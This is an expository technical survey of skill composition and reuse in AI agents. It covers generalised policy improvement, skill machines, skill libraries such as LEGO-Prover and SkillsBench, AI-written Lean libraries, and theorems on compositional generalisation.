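Generalised policy improvement promises less but works with any stored policies, even when outcomes are random. It comes from Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. For each action, the agent asks what return it would get if one of its stored policies took over afterwards, and it takes the action with the best answer:

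$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

The resulting policy is never worse on the new task than any policy in the library. If the agent made this choice once and then followed the chosen policy, it would match the best of them, and choosing again at every step cannot make it do worse. When the value estimates are wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the resulting policy can be worse than the best library policy by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 times $\varepsilon$ for a discount factor of 0.99.

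The formula needs the value of every old policy on the new task, and successor features provide it cheaply. Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of measurable features, $\phi \cdot w$. The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the discounted totals of those features that the agent can expect under policy $\pi$, so

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

Suppose a delivery robot's fast route results in 5 deliveries and 4 disturbances to office workers, and its quiet route results in 3 and 1. If each delivery adds 1 to a route's value and each disturbance subtracts 0.2, the fast route is worth 4.2 and the quiet one 2.8. If each disturbance subtracts 1 instead, the fast route is worth 1 and the quiet one 2. The robot can compare the routes whenever these weights change without driving either again. When no weights reproduce the reward exactly, an engineer can use the closest fit,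 as *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, but the values are then approximate.

Barreto and colleagues also bound how far the new policy can fall short of the best possible one. The bound grows with the distance between the new task's weights and the nearest weights the agent has trained on. Their method earned more than twice the average return of an earlier policy-reuse method in a test of 250 consecutive navigation tasks, where the rewards for three kinds of object kept changing. A simulated robot arm trained on 4 target positions also improved on 8 others.

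The four rooms show how this differs from the Boolean rules. With one feature for each goal and one for each step taken, weights can describe all 16 tasks. Suppose the library holds only the ordinary policies for North and West, and the new task wants the northwest goal. Generalised policy improvement succeeds from the cell beside the doorway, because the robot follows West through the doorway and then North to the northwest goal, which is now the nearest northern one. It fails from the centre of the southeast room. No single move takes the robot to a cell from which either stored policy would reach the northwest goal, so the robot avoids further step penalties by staying, which ends the episode at the wrong goal. The guarantee still holds, because North and West would also have ended at wrong goals, after six penalised moves. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that picking the best goal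 from an extended value function is itself generalised policy improvement over a library with one policy per goal, so much of the difference comes from which policies the library holds.

The guarantee also depends on the environment staying the same, and other agents can change it. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, prove that if every member of a team applies the rule to its own library, the team can do worse than with any of its stored joint policies. This can happen even when each agent's reward depends only on its own actions, because each agent values its choices assuming that its teammates will behave as they did before. The guarantee holds again if the whole team switches between stored joint policies together, but then agents can't follow their parts of different joint policies at the same time.

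### Skill machines

*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) adds order in time. A user writes the task in temporal logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". For example, the task might be "collect coffee, then go to the office, and never touch a decoration". Software translates this into a reward machine, a diagram of the task's stages with a reward for completing the task. It then plans on the diagram, without moving the robot, to choose the condition to aim for at each stage and the ones to avoid. The agent uses the Boolean rules to combine its basic skills into one skill for each stage. The diagram and these combined skills together form the skill machine.

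The Boolean "not" applies only to where the agent ends up, so it can't express "never" by itself. The agent therefore records which constraints it has broken since the stage began. Reaching the coffee with the decorations intact and reaching it after breaking one then count as different goals, so the agent can use the Boolean rules to distinguish them.

The resulting policy provably completes the task if the basic skills are optimal, actions have deterministic outcomes, and the agent can meet every condition in the diagram from every state. It may take a longer route than necessary because the agent optimises each stage separately. In a small office grid, the agent learned 11 basic skills in 100,000 training steps, then used them to complete four tasks near-optimally without further learning. The hardest task was to deliver mail until none was left, deliver coffee while people were in the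 office, and then patrol the corner rooms, all without breaking a decoration. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to learn this task in 400,000 steps, although a method based on options succeeded.

In a video game with image input, the basic skills were imperfect, but average results were still very close to optimal. On the two tasks with the hardest constraints, such as collecting blue objects or squares but never blue squares, small errors sometimes compounded into failure.

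Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested what happens when the agent can't meet every condition from every state. In one test, they turned a coffee point into a trap that the agent could enter but not leave. When the agent started near the trap, it went there for coffee and never reached the office. The options method failed in the same way because it also headed for the nearest coffee. In a second test, the agent had to reach the office, but only after getting coffee. The quickest route on the diagram required being at the coffee point and the office at the same moment. No such place existed, so the agent failed every time. In both tests, the agent learned the best policy after further training on the task, starting from the combined skills.

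## Skill libraries and actual reuse

The agents described so far combined skills that a researcher had chosen in advance. A system with a skill library adds to its own collection as it works. Suppose an office agent writes a program to total a year of travel expenses from a spreadsheet. The system then extracts a part that might be useful elsewhere, such as twenty lines that convert dates from three formats into one. It checks this routine on a few examples and stores it with a short description. For a later task, the system compares the request with the stored descriptions and retrieves the closest matches. The agent then writes a new program that calls the date routine. The system can store that program too, so stored routines can call other stored routines.

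Every step can fail. The extracted routine may depend on a column name that occurs only in the first spreadsheet. Tests on three dates may miss an error in how the routine reads a fourth. A similarity search may return a routine for printing calendars instead of the one for reading dates. The agent may also ignore the search results and write its own code, in which case the library costs money to run and contributes nothing to the answer.

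### From compressed programs to instruction files

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, was an influential early system of this kind. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) describes how it learned to write programs for text editing and drawing by building a library of increasingly complex functions. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) explains that the principle behind such systems is to choose the routines that most shorten a whole collection of programs.

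Suppose a piece of code is $L$ symbols long and occurs $n$ times, and a call to a stored routine takes $c$ symbols. Writing the code out every time takes $nL$ symbols. Storing it once and calling it takes $L + nc$, so the library saves

$$nL - (L + nc) = (n-1)L - nc.$$

With $L = 30$ and $c = 3$, storing a routine saves 240 symbols if it occurs ten times and 24 if it occurs twice, but adds 3 if it occurs only once. A system that compresses its programs therefore gains nothing by storing a routine until the same code has appeared at least twice.

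Voyager, a Minecraft agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, stored skills without this requirement. A language model wrote each skill as a short program, ran it in the game and kept it if it worked. *SkillLens* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a flat library, in which the agent uses each skill whole or not at all. A flat library can grow quickly because one success is enough to add a skill.

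The SKILL.md folders of 2025 and 2026 extended skill libraries from programs to written instructions, which both people and agents can write. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 47,150 different skills from public repositories, marketplaces and partner companies. Installing files from strangers is a security risk, and the number of skills available doesn't measure how often an agent benefits from the same one more than once.

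### Use and reuse

A system uses a stored routine when the routine appears in a solution, and reuses it when that solution is for a task other than the one the routine was made for. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues count reuse from finished proofs, so a lemma (a small proved statement that helps to prove larger ones) that appears in $n+1$ proofs has $n$ reuses. This count misses the reuse of a lemma that the system made for one problem and used only in another, because the lemma appears in just one proof.

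Copying with changes is harder to classify. If an agent takes the date routine, renames two variables and adds a fourth format, a search for identical text finds nothing. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues call this soft use and measure it by the share of a lemma's words and symbols that someone would have to delete or replace for the lemma to appear inside the solution. A ten-symbol lemma that needs two changes scores 20%. An agent may also need only part of a skill, and a count of whole skills would miss that reuse. The SkillLens system breaks skills into strategies, procedures and single actions, and a language model decides whether to accept each piece, break it down further, rewrite it or skip it. Yu and colleagues report that this raised success on a set of simulated household tasks from 45.0% to 51.3%.

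### The LEGO-Prover re-examination

LEGO-Prover, a system from 2024, turns mathematical proofs written in English into proofs that the program Isabelle can check. Its prover processes split a problem into steps, request lemmas that might help, retrieve lemmas from the library and write the formal proof. Its evolver processes run at the same time, proving the requested lemmas and rewriting stored ones to make them more useful. The developers reported the best results of the time and attributed them to the growing library.

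Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked the logs released by LEGO-Prover's developers. The system had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 reached the prover in its final attempts on the problems it solved. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. In a test on 12 problems, the system solved only one fewer when the researchers stopped it from sharing anything between problems.

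The 2025 study reran LEGO-Prover with newer models. With GPT-4o mini, three runs on the full test set produced 189 proofs, and the system gave the prover 583 different lemmas while finding them. The prover copied a retrieved lemma word for word into 13 of the 189 proofs, so it could use the library. No lemma appeared word for word in two proofs. One lemma's name did, but in a faulty step that an automatic correction later replaced. Runs with GPT-4o and o3-mini on parts of the test set produced no reuse. Counting lemmas that appear in more than one proof would miss a lemma that was made for one problem and used only in the proof of another. Even if all 13 copies were of this kind, they would account for only 7% of the proofs.

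LEGO-Prover's developers argued that many lemmas help as examples even when the prover can't copy them. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared the retrieved lemmas with others that the system had written but not shown to the prover. The retrieved lemmas resembled the solutions more closely, which is evidence of this soft use. But the two groups did not differ significantly when the researchers looked for lemmas that resembled two different solutions. The lemmas seem to have been too specific to help with a second problem.

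LEGO-Prover nevertheless beat a simpler method with two of the three models when both had the same number of attempts. In the simpler method, the model turns the English proof directly into a formal one, without a library. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much with GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, and 14 times as much with o3-mini, partly because of the evolvers. The table shows average success rates on the larger problem sets.

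| Model and share of the test set | Simpler method | LEGO-Prover, same attempts | LEGO-Prover, same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, a fifth | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, a tenth | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, a tenth | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

LEGO-Prover's gains over the simpler method with GPT-4o and o3-mini vanished once both had the same budget. With GPT-4o mini, LEGO-Prover was behind even before the budgets were matched. A library may need time to grow before it helps, and matching the budgets cut LEGO-Prover to a handful of attempts. The researchers therefore also let the simpler method continue until it had spent about as much as a full LEGO-Prover run. The simpler method matched or beat LEGO-Prover throughout, although the o3-mini comparison was too expensive to complete.

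TroVE, which stores Python functions for mathematical word problems, reused them almost as little. In the 2024 study it made three correct reuses in 3,201 questions, all of functions that test whether a number is prime or a perfect square. With reuse switched off and the same 15 candidate answers per question, it did better in three of the four subjects tested. The researchers attribute TroVE's gains to the majority vote among those answers.

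These results are strong evidence about two systems but much weaker evidence about libraries in general. A tenth of the test set is only about 24 problems, and the models tested are far behind those of late 2026. Competition problems may also have little in common, which would leave an agent little to reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect the same of TroVE's word problems, whose shared parts Python's standard libraries already cover.

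### Machine-checked lemmas in large libraries

A growing body of formal mathematics offers much more to reuse. In Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof, a lemma's statement gives its exact assumptions and conclusion. Later proofs depend only on that statement, and the checker rejects any use that doesn't fit it. A stored lemma therefore can't fail the way the date routine can, although its statement may still not mean what its author intended.

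AI systems now write Lean libraries with millions of lines. Asher and Pellegrino compared four of them with three libraries in which people review every contribution, including Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics. For each declaration, such as a theorem or definition, they counted how many other declarations in the same library refer to it.

| Library | Written by | Declarations | Used from another file | Text in declarations used exactly once | Private |
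|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 254,173 | 29% | 31% | 1% |
| CSLib | People | 4,776 | 30% | 36% | 4% |
| PhysLib | People | 13,915 | 39% | 43% | 3% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 38,365 | 22% | 37% | 17% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 366,101 | 42% | 42% | 14% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 109,786 | 38% | 51% | 19% |
| Atlas | AI | 84,645 | 14% | 61% | 37% |

These figures are the best available counterexample to the LEGO-Prover result, because they indicate that AI systems can write lemmas that later proofs use repeatedly. In Tau Ceti, 42% of declarations are used in another file, a larger share than in Mathlib. Among declarations used at least once, the share used two or more times is within the range of Mathlib's subject areas in every library except Atlas.

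AI-written Lean libraries still reuse less than they could. A Lean author can prove an intermediate fact as a separate lemma or inside a longer proof, where nothing else can refer to it. The AI-written libraries contain between 0.81 and 3.22 such inline facts per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-written ones. The AI-written libraries also mark far more declarations private, which prevents other files from using them. In Atlas and CSLib Frontier, half or more of the text is in declarations used exactly once, mostly in chains of lemmas that lead to a single result. A library's purpose explains part of the gap between AI-written and human-written libraries. Mathlib's community also keeps an archive of one-off proofs, which average 0.89 inline facts per theorem. But only about 3% of the archive's declarations are private, so purpose doesn't explain why the AI-written libraries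 have so many private declarations.

Writing for reuse requires guessing what other people will need. In *EconCSLib* (2026), a Lean library for economics and computation, an AI agent formalises one research paper at a time and moves a statement into the shared library when it judges that other papers are likely to need it. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) examines an expert reviewer's objections to AI-written Lean code, such as duplicated definitions and overly specific lemmas. A benchmark that only counts proved theorems does not penalise either fault, so a system can score well while building a poor library.

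The counts in *Lean Census* also don't show whether reuse saves work. They record that one declaration refers to another, but not how much work the later proof would have taken without the lemma. They also depend on what counts as a separate task. If a large theorem's proof is spread over ten files and calls the same lemma in each, the lemma has many uses but all of them are for one task.

### Skills written by people and by agents

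LEGO-Prover both wrote and used its library, so its failure could come from either task. *SkillsBench* tests how well agents use skills written by people. Li and colleagues ran 84 tasks with seven combinations of model and agent software, five times each. The agent had either no skills, skills prepared by people, or an instruction to write down relevant procedures before starting. The prepared skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 percentage points before rounding. Self-written skills, which Li and colleagues could test in five of the seven combinations, lowered the rate by 1.3 points.

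With prepared skills, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 27.7% of tasks, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 passed 22.0% without them. But the skills lowered pass rates on 16 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points. Tasks that came with two or three skills gained 18.6 points on average, while those with four or more gained only 5.9.

The self-written skill condition tests whether a model does better after writing down what it already knows. The agent wrote its skill before attempting the task, so it had no experience to draw on, and there was no later task on which to reuse the skill. The result therefore does not show how well libraries that agents build for themselves work in general.

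The evidence for the gain from prepared skills also has weaknesses. *SkillsBench Review*, a critical essay on the benchmark, notes that the same people wrote the tasks and the skills. In one task, the agent must compare hedge-fund holdings in two quarters of 2025, and the skill includes a script written for those quarters. The agent also never has to find the right skill in a large collection, so the essay suggests that the 16.2-point gain may be an upper bound. The largest gain, in healthcare, is based on two tasks. Jiang and colleagues call for independent replication and note that differences between fields may reflect how strict the tests are or how well the skills are written. Li and colleagues also note that skills lengthen the prompt, and that they did not compare skills with irrelevant text of the same length.

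By the definition above, *SkillsBench* measures use. Its rules require each skill to suit a whole class of tasks, but the main comparison tests each skill only on the task it came with. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring reuse by testing skills that agents have learned on several instances of the same kind of task. Learned skills helped more on tasks with a clear, repeatable workflow and could hurt performance on open-ended tasks.

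*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a skill library that grows over time. It used 100 tasks in each of five fields, such as law and finance, ordered so that later tasks need abilities used in earlier ones. After each task, the agent received feedback and could create or revise skills. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, agents that worked through the sequence did better than agents that started each task afresh, counting only tasks where both gave a valid answer.

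That improvement could come from the skills or from remembering earlier tasks. Guan and colleagues separated the two effects by testing an agent that kept the same history and feedback but could not write skills. Across two models and three fields, the average score was 0.469 for agents that started fresh, 0.585 for agents with history alone, and 0.582 for agents with history and a skill library. The library therefore did not raise the average score beyond what history alone achieved. Compared with history alone, agents with a library did at least as well in all six comparisons on questions with one exact answer, but worse in five of six on open-ended answers.

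The agents with a library also had the history, so this comparison doesn't measure how well a library works in place of the history. An agent that has done ten thousand tasks can't reread them all, so a short file of procedures may be its only practical memory. The benchmark does show that building such a file takes some ability. GPT-4o stored more skills than the stronger GPT-5.3-Codex and used them less often, apparently because it kept writing narrow new ones instead of merging related experience.

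### Upkeep

A skill library can get worse even if it was good when it was written. For example, the office agent's date routine becomes outdated if a software update renames a function it calls. The library may also hold four near-copies of that routine, which crowd other skills out of the search results. Another routine may return dates as text when the next skill in a plan requires numbers, so the two are incompatible even though each works alone.

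*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) treats such faults as debt that a library accumulates, because fixing one failed run leaves the fault in the library for the next run. The software records what each skill needs, does and produces, how to check its output, and how it is known to fail. It then merges duplicates, repairs or retires failing skills, adds missing checks, and inserts adapters that convert one skill's output into the form another requires.

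Cleaning a library of 200 skills in this way raised seven existing agents' success rates on household tasks by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. The skills came from *SkillsBench*, where people had already reviewed them, so there may have been little to clean. Song and colleagues also enlarged the library to 2,000 skills by adding deliberately damaged copies. The success rate fell from 43.4% to 35.9% for an agent that combined keyword search with search by meaning, but only from 51.0% to 49.4% for one that had a language model choose the skills. Clutter seems to do more harm when the search results aren't checked before the agent uses them. But real libraries may decay differently from synthetic ones.

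Lean makes upkeep easier because the checker reports every proof that an update breaks. *Lean Pool* (2026) is a collection of 211 Lean projects that AI agents maintain. When Mathlib changes, an agent moves the collection to the new version and fixes the resulting errors. The collection has been through six Lean version changes this way. A written instruction that has become wrong produces no error message, so someone has to notice that the agent is failing and trace the failure to the instruction.

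*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives written skills something comparable to a checker, although it tests them against past runs rather than proving them correct. Each skill has a purpose, a procedure, a version number and a rubric, which is a list of observable conditions that a run should meet if the skill applies and the agent follows it. The system scores every run against the rubrics of the skills that apply, and a run passes if it meets at least 70% of the weighted conditions and breaks none of the mandatory ones. The system then compares this verdict with whether the task succeeded. A rubric may be too lenient if a run passes but the task fails, or too strict if the run fails but the task succeeds.

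A language model proposes revisions to a skill's rubric, and the system accepts one only if it does no worse than the old version on stored runs by three measures: how often the rubric disagrees with the outcome, its balanced accuracy, and the share of successful runs it wrongly fails. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of successes and failures that the rubric gets right. Suppose a skill has 20 stored runs, of which 10 succeeded. The current rubric passes 8 of the successes and 5 of the failures, so it disagrees with the outcome 7 times. A proposed revision passes 7 successes and 1 failure, which reduces the disagreements to 4 and raises balanced accuracy from 65% to 80%. The system still rejects the revision because it wrongly fails 30% of successful runs, up from 20%. This rule protects behaviour that is known to work, but it also blocks some improvements.

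A trained agent with this system succeeded on household tasks 95.3% of the time. It succeeded 73.4% of the time with a fixed library, and 68.8% when the system could add skills but never revise old ones. Without the rule for accepting revisions, the system made 46 revisions instead of 10 and reached 75.0%. Choosing skills by similarity alone, without checking whether they applied, gave 71.9%. These results suggest that adding skills is not enough, but the lower figures are too close together to establish that adding skills is harmful.

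Ma and colleagues also tested the fully trained agent while changing only its library. It succeeded in 78.6% of tasks with no library, 89.0% with the original one and 95.3% with the revised one. The agent had trained alongside the library, so removing it may have lowered the success rate partly because the agent had learned to rely on it.

### What a fair test of reuse must measure

A fair test has to begin with the agent's logs, because an agent can score high without using the library. For each stored routine, the tester needs to count the different tasks whose solutions contain an exact or modified copy of it. Two solutions by the same model may look alike anyway, so modified copies need a baseline, such as the similarity between solutions and routines that the agent never saw.

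The cost of a skill library has to include building, searching and maintaining it. Suppose ten skills cost \$20 to write and check, searching the library costs 5 cents per task, and each reuse saves 50 cents. Over 100 tasks the library costs \$25, so it needs 50 reuses to break even, or one for every two tasks. Maintenance raises that number. A fair comparison also gives the agent without a library the same total to spend on extra attempts, and LEGO-Prover failed that comparison.

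The comparison agent should also keep the same history and feedback, as in *ContinualSkillBench*, or a benefit of memory will look like a benefit of skills. The tasks need something in common, and the tester should know what it is. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues propose generating problems from a known library, so that a system that finds nothing to reuse has clearly missed something. *SkillsBench Review* recommends that skill writers not see the full test task. The agent should then have to pick the skill from a realistic collection. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) sets out a design that includes this choice, comparing no skill, a hand-picked skill and automatic selection from an installed library, each with and without memory of earlier work.

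The Lean libraries would suit such a test, since the checker verifies each proof and the references between declarations show what each proof used. Two copies of the same AI prover could attempt the same new theorems on the same budget, both with Mathlib but only one with the lemmas that AI systems have added since. The library would be worthwhile if the copy with the added lemmas proved more theorems, and the extra theorems were valuable enough to justify the work of writing and maintaining those lemmas.

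## Why recombining skills can solve new problems

The low reuse in LEGO-Prover and TroVE does not settle whether recombination can work in principle. The argument that it can has four premises:

1. A few skills generate very many tasks.
2. New situations are often new combinations of known parts.
3. Each skill still works on the inputs that other skills hand it.
4. The system can find the right combination.

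If all four premises hold, a system that has learned a few skills can solve many tasks it never trained on. The argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, a robot may have every skill that a delivery needs and still fail to work out the order in which to use them.

### Counting the tasks

Suppose a system has $k$ skills and each task is a chain of $d$ skills, with repeats allowed. Each place in the chain can hold any of the $k$ skills, so there are $k^d$ possible chains. Ten skills in chains of six give a million tasks, and an eleventh skill adds about 770,000 more.

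Most of these chains are impossible or useless. The delivery robot can't pick up a second parcel while its gripper is full, and opening a door and then closing it achieves nothing. If only three of the ten skills can follow any given skill, the number of chains of six falls from a million to $10 \times 3^5 = 2{,}430$. That is still a lot, and the number triples with each extra step. But if only one skill can follow each, there are only ten chains of any given length. The premise therefore depends on having skills whose exit conditions satisfy the entry conditions of several others.

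Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, set two conditions for a compositional task family. Different selections of parts must give different tasks, and the rule for combining parts must have a description whose length grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of parts in a task. Without the second condition, every combination could be a special case, and learning some of them would reveal nothing about the rest.

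The formula also doesn't distinguish new chains from longer ones, and a system may handle one kind but not the other. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) separates success on new combinations of a familiar length from success on problems larger than any in training.

### How few training tasks can suffice

A large number of tasks is useful only if the system can learn them from a small share of them. The simplest case where it can is when the effects of the parts add up. Suppose a delivery's time is the route time plus the handling time for that type of parcel. Route 1 takes 40 seconds with parcel A and 50 with parcel B, and route 2 takes 60 with parcel A. Route 2 with parcel B must then take 70. With ten routes and ten types of parcel, 19 well-chosen combinations determine all 100. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis et al., 2025)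 proves a similar result for vision models. A few observed combinations are enough for perfect generalisation if the model represents each combination of concepts as a sum of separate parts.

The 19 combinations have to link all the routes and parcel types together. Suppose five of the routes only ever occur with five of the parcel types, and the other five routes only with the other five types. Adding 10 seconds to every route in the first group and subtracting 10 from every parcel type in that group would leave all the observed times unchanged, but it would change the prediction for every first-group route with a second-group parcel. Redhardt and colleagues require the training tasks to include every part and to be connected, meaning that no group of parts always appears separately from the rest. They prove that without this connection, different task families can produce identical training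 data.

The formula also has to be true. If a heavy parcel slows the robot only on the route with a ramp, the predicted 70 seconds is wrong. This error would not show up in the 19 observations, because an additive formula can always fit them exactly.

In *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, Ahuja and Mansouri (2024) study restricted versions of four kinds of neural network, including the transformers used in language models. They prove that a model with the lowest possible training error is also right on new combinations of familiar values and on sequences longer than those in training. They illustrate the problem of new combinations with a model that learns to multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. The training pairs fill a diamond in the middle of the square of possible pairs, and the test pairs lie in the corners. Each number takes every value from 0 to 1 during training,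 although the training pairs cover only half of the square.

The proof for the simplest network works much like the delivery-time example. The network transforms each item separately, adds the results and passes the sum through an invertible function. If the network matches the true rule throughout the training region, their outputs must also change at the same rate when one item varies. This determines what each item contributes, and the contributions then add up correctly in combinations that training left out.

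The theorem makes strong assumptions: training data are unlimited, training finds the minimum, and the network can represent the true rule. Each item must take its full range of values, and for the transformer, so must each pair of items. The network must also have limited capacity, because one that can represent any function could follow the true rule inside the diamond, add a constant in the corners, and still get a perfect training score. The theorem therefore does not cover large, flexible networks. It doesn't show that they fail, either, because ordinary training might never arrive at such a function. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition that applies to neural networks more generally. According to the paper, Ahuja and Mansouri's choice of network supplies a structure that matches the task,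 while varied data and limited capacity keep the network's internal representations unambiguous and small.

Redhardt and colleagues prove that a standard network can approximate a broad class of task families to within an error $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon} + M$ neurons, where $M$ is the number of parts. Memorising every task separately would take exponentially many neurons. The general solution is therefore much smaller than the memorised one, which may be why training often found it in their experiments. But the theorem proves only that this solution exists, and it is still unknown when training is certain to find it.

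Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, put a number on the training tasks. With $D$ choices at each of $T$ steps there are $D^T$ tasks, and they prove that a suitable learner needs only

$$n = D \ln(100\,DT)$$

tasks, drawn at random, to identify any new task with at most a 2% chance of error. For ten choices and six steps, that is 87 tasks out of a million. The formula comes from asking how many tasks it takes to see every choice at every step. A given choice at a given step is absent from all $n$ tasks with probability $(1-1/D)^n$, which is at most $e^{-n/D}$. There are 60 such choices, and with 87 tasks the chance that any of them is missing is at most $60\,e^{-8.7}$, or 1%. The other 1% allows for mistakes in identifying the new task.

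This theorem assumes that the learner has unlimited examples of each training task and that a wrong guess about any step detectably changes the results. The examples must also show the result of every step. If they show only the final answer, the whole chain is a single step with a million choices, and the saving disappears. Selecting the training tasks at random also matters. When Abedsoltan and colleagues removed every training task that had one particular part in second place, their model did no better than chance on those tasks, although it had trained on that part in other places.

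### Known parts in new situations

A new office building mostly contains familiar things, such as hinged doors, corridors and parcels, in an unfamiliar arrangement. Some buildings also have a revolving door, which the robot can't get through by recombining its skills for hinged doors. Whether new situations are mostly new arrangements of familiar things varies by field. The LEGO-Prover results suggest that competition mathematics may be a poor field for recombination.

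It can be hard to tell whether a case is a combination of known parts. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact criterion for learners that rely on swapping equivalent parts. Suppose a courier's price depends on the service and the address's postal zone, but the learner sees only addresses, services and prices. If standard delivery to two addresses costs the same, that is some evidence that the addresses are interchangeable. A learner that has also seen the express price for the first address can then predict the same price for the second. This method lets it predict only the cases it can reach from training examples by a series of such swaps.

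One matching price may be a coincidence, so Chang and colleagues count how many services the two addresses have matched on. A rare combination may have only one or two matches supporting it. In their experiments, models learned such cases late or poorly, so a combination of known parts can still be effectively new to the model.

Another objection is that parts interact. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must put one object in a container and then a second object in a different container. The instruction names both objects but only the second container. Experience with every object and every container isn't enough, because the robot must choose the first container based on where the second object will go.

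If parts interact only in pairs, training can cover the interactions without including every task. In another of Wang and colleagues' sets of tasks, the robot places one of four objects in one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. These contain 48 pairs, such as a particular object with a particular button. Each task includes three pairs, so covering them all takes at least 16 tasks, and some sets of 16 include each pair exactly once. Training on such a set worked about as well as training on all 64. But if an object needs special handling only with a particular container and button together, a training set that covers every pair may miss that combination. Covering every combination of three takes all 64 tasks.

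### Inputs from other skills

Engineers usually measure a skill's error rate on atomic tasks, where they choose the starting conditions. In a composed task, earlier skills create those conditions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on how much this difference can affect the error rate.

Call a skill together with the input it receives a context, $c$. Let $e(c)$ be the probability of a mistake in that context and $q(c)$ its share of the atomic data. The atomic error is then

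$$\varepsilon = \sum_c q(c)\,e(c).$$

In a composed task with $T$ steps, each step has some probability of presenting context $c$, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. The sum of these probabilities over all the steps is $m(c)$, the expected number of times $c$ appears in a run without mistakes.

A run can fail only if some step contains its first mistake. The probability that the first mistake comes at a given step is no greater than the probability of a mistake there when all earlier steps were right. Adding over the steps gives

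$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \sum_c m(c)\,e(c) = \sum_c \frac{m(c)}{q(c)}\,q(c)\,e(c) \le C\,\varepsilon,$$

where the coverage factor $C$ is the largest value of $m(c)/q(c)$ over all contexts. Composed failure is therefore at most the coverage factor times the atomic error.

The factor can't be smaller than the number of steps, $T$, because the $m(c)$ add up to $T$ and the $q(c)$ add up to 1. It equals $T$ only when the atomic data contain every context in the same proportions as composed runs do. With ten steps, matched data and an atomic error of 0.5%, the chance of failure is at most 5%. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, the chance would be 4.9%, which is close to the bound. The bound also holds when mistakes are concentrated in one step. He et al. prove this with a system that inserts the numbers 1 to $T$ into a list and always gets the last one wrong. With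 200 numbers, its atomic error is 0.5%, yet every composed run fails.

Poor coverage weakens the bound much faster than extra steps do. Suppose we expect the corridor skill to encounter a tall box in front of the camera a total of 0.1 times per delivery, but only 0.001 of the atomic data show this. The coverage factor is then at least 0.1/0.001 = 100. With the same 0.5% atomic error, the bound is at least 50%.

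Someone who knows these frequencies can calculate a tighter limit than the 50% bound, which reflects weak evidence and is not a forecast. Even if the robot fails every time a box blocks its view, those failures account for 0.1 percentage points of the atomic error and at most 10 points of composed failure. If the delivery has ten steps and the data otherwise match it, the remaining 0.4 points of atomic error add at most about 4 points. The true chance of failure is therefore at most 14%, nearly three times the limit for fully matched data.

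If the atomic data contain no blocked views, $q(c)$ is zero and the bound doesn't apply. The robot's behaviour in that context has no effect on its atomic error, so a robot with a perfect atomic record could still fail on every delivery of a tall box. More atomic trials of the same kind would not help, but trials with a box in the gripper would.

Some contexts can't occur in atomic data, however carefully an engineer collects it. Suppose the robot must fetch a parcel from one room and a form from another, then deliver them together. At the start, two skill calls are ready, and the robot has to choose one. An atomic task has only one skill call, so it never involves this choice. He and colleagues therefore treat branching tasks like this one as a separate level of difficulty, where even perfect accuracy on atomic tasks doesn't guarantee success without further assumptions.

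The bound is also optimistic because it assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the context, not on the rest of the task. A language model that inserts a number correctly when that is the whole request may get it wrong in the middle of a long list of operations. The failure rate on the composed task could then exceed the bound, even with perfectly matched data.

Giving each skill only its own instruction removes part of this problem. Wang and colleagues bound the gap between training and test error in terms of three differences: how often each instruction occurs, which other instructions accompany it, and what the robot then sees and has to do. A policy that receives only the current instruction eliminates the difference in accompanying instructions, but not the difference in what the robot sees and has to do, because earlier steps still change what is in front of the camera.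 Such a policy may also lack information it needs, for example when the right container depends on another part of the task.

### From composed tasks back to single skills

Evidence transfers more easily from a whole task to its steps than from the steps to the whole task. Suppose the robot fails 5% of its deliveries, only one skill is available for the first step, and a mistake in that step always ruins the delivery. The first step then goes wrong at most 5% of the time, however many steps follow. In trained language models, He and colleagues found a matching asymmetry, where practice on composed tasks carried over to atomic ones more reliably than the reverse.

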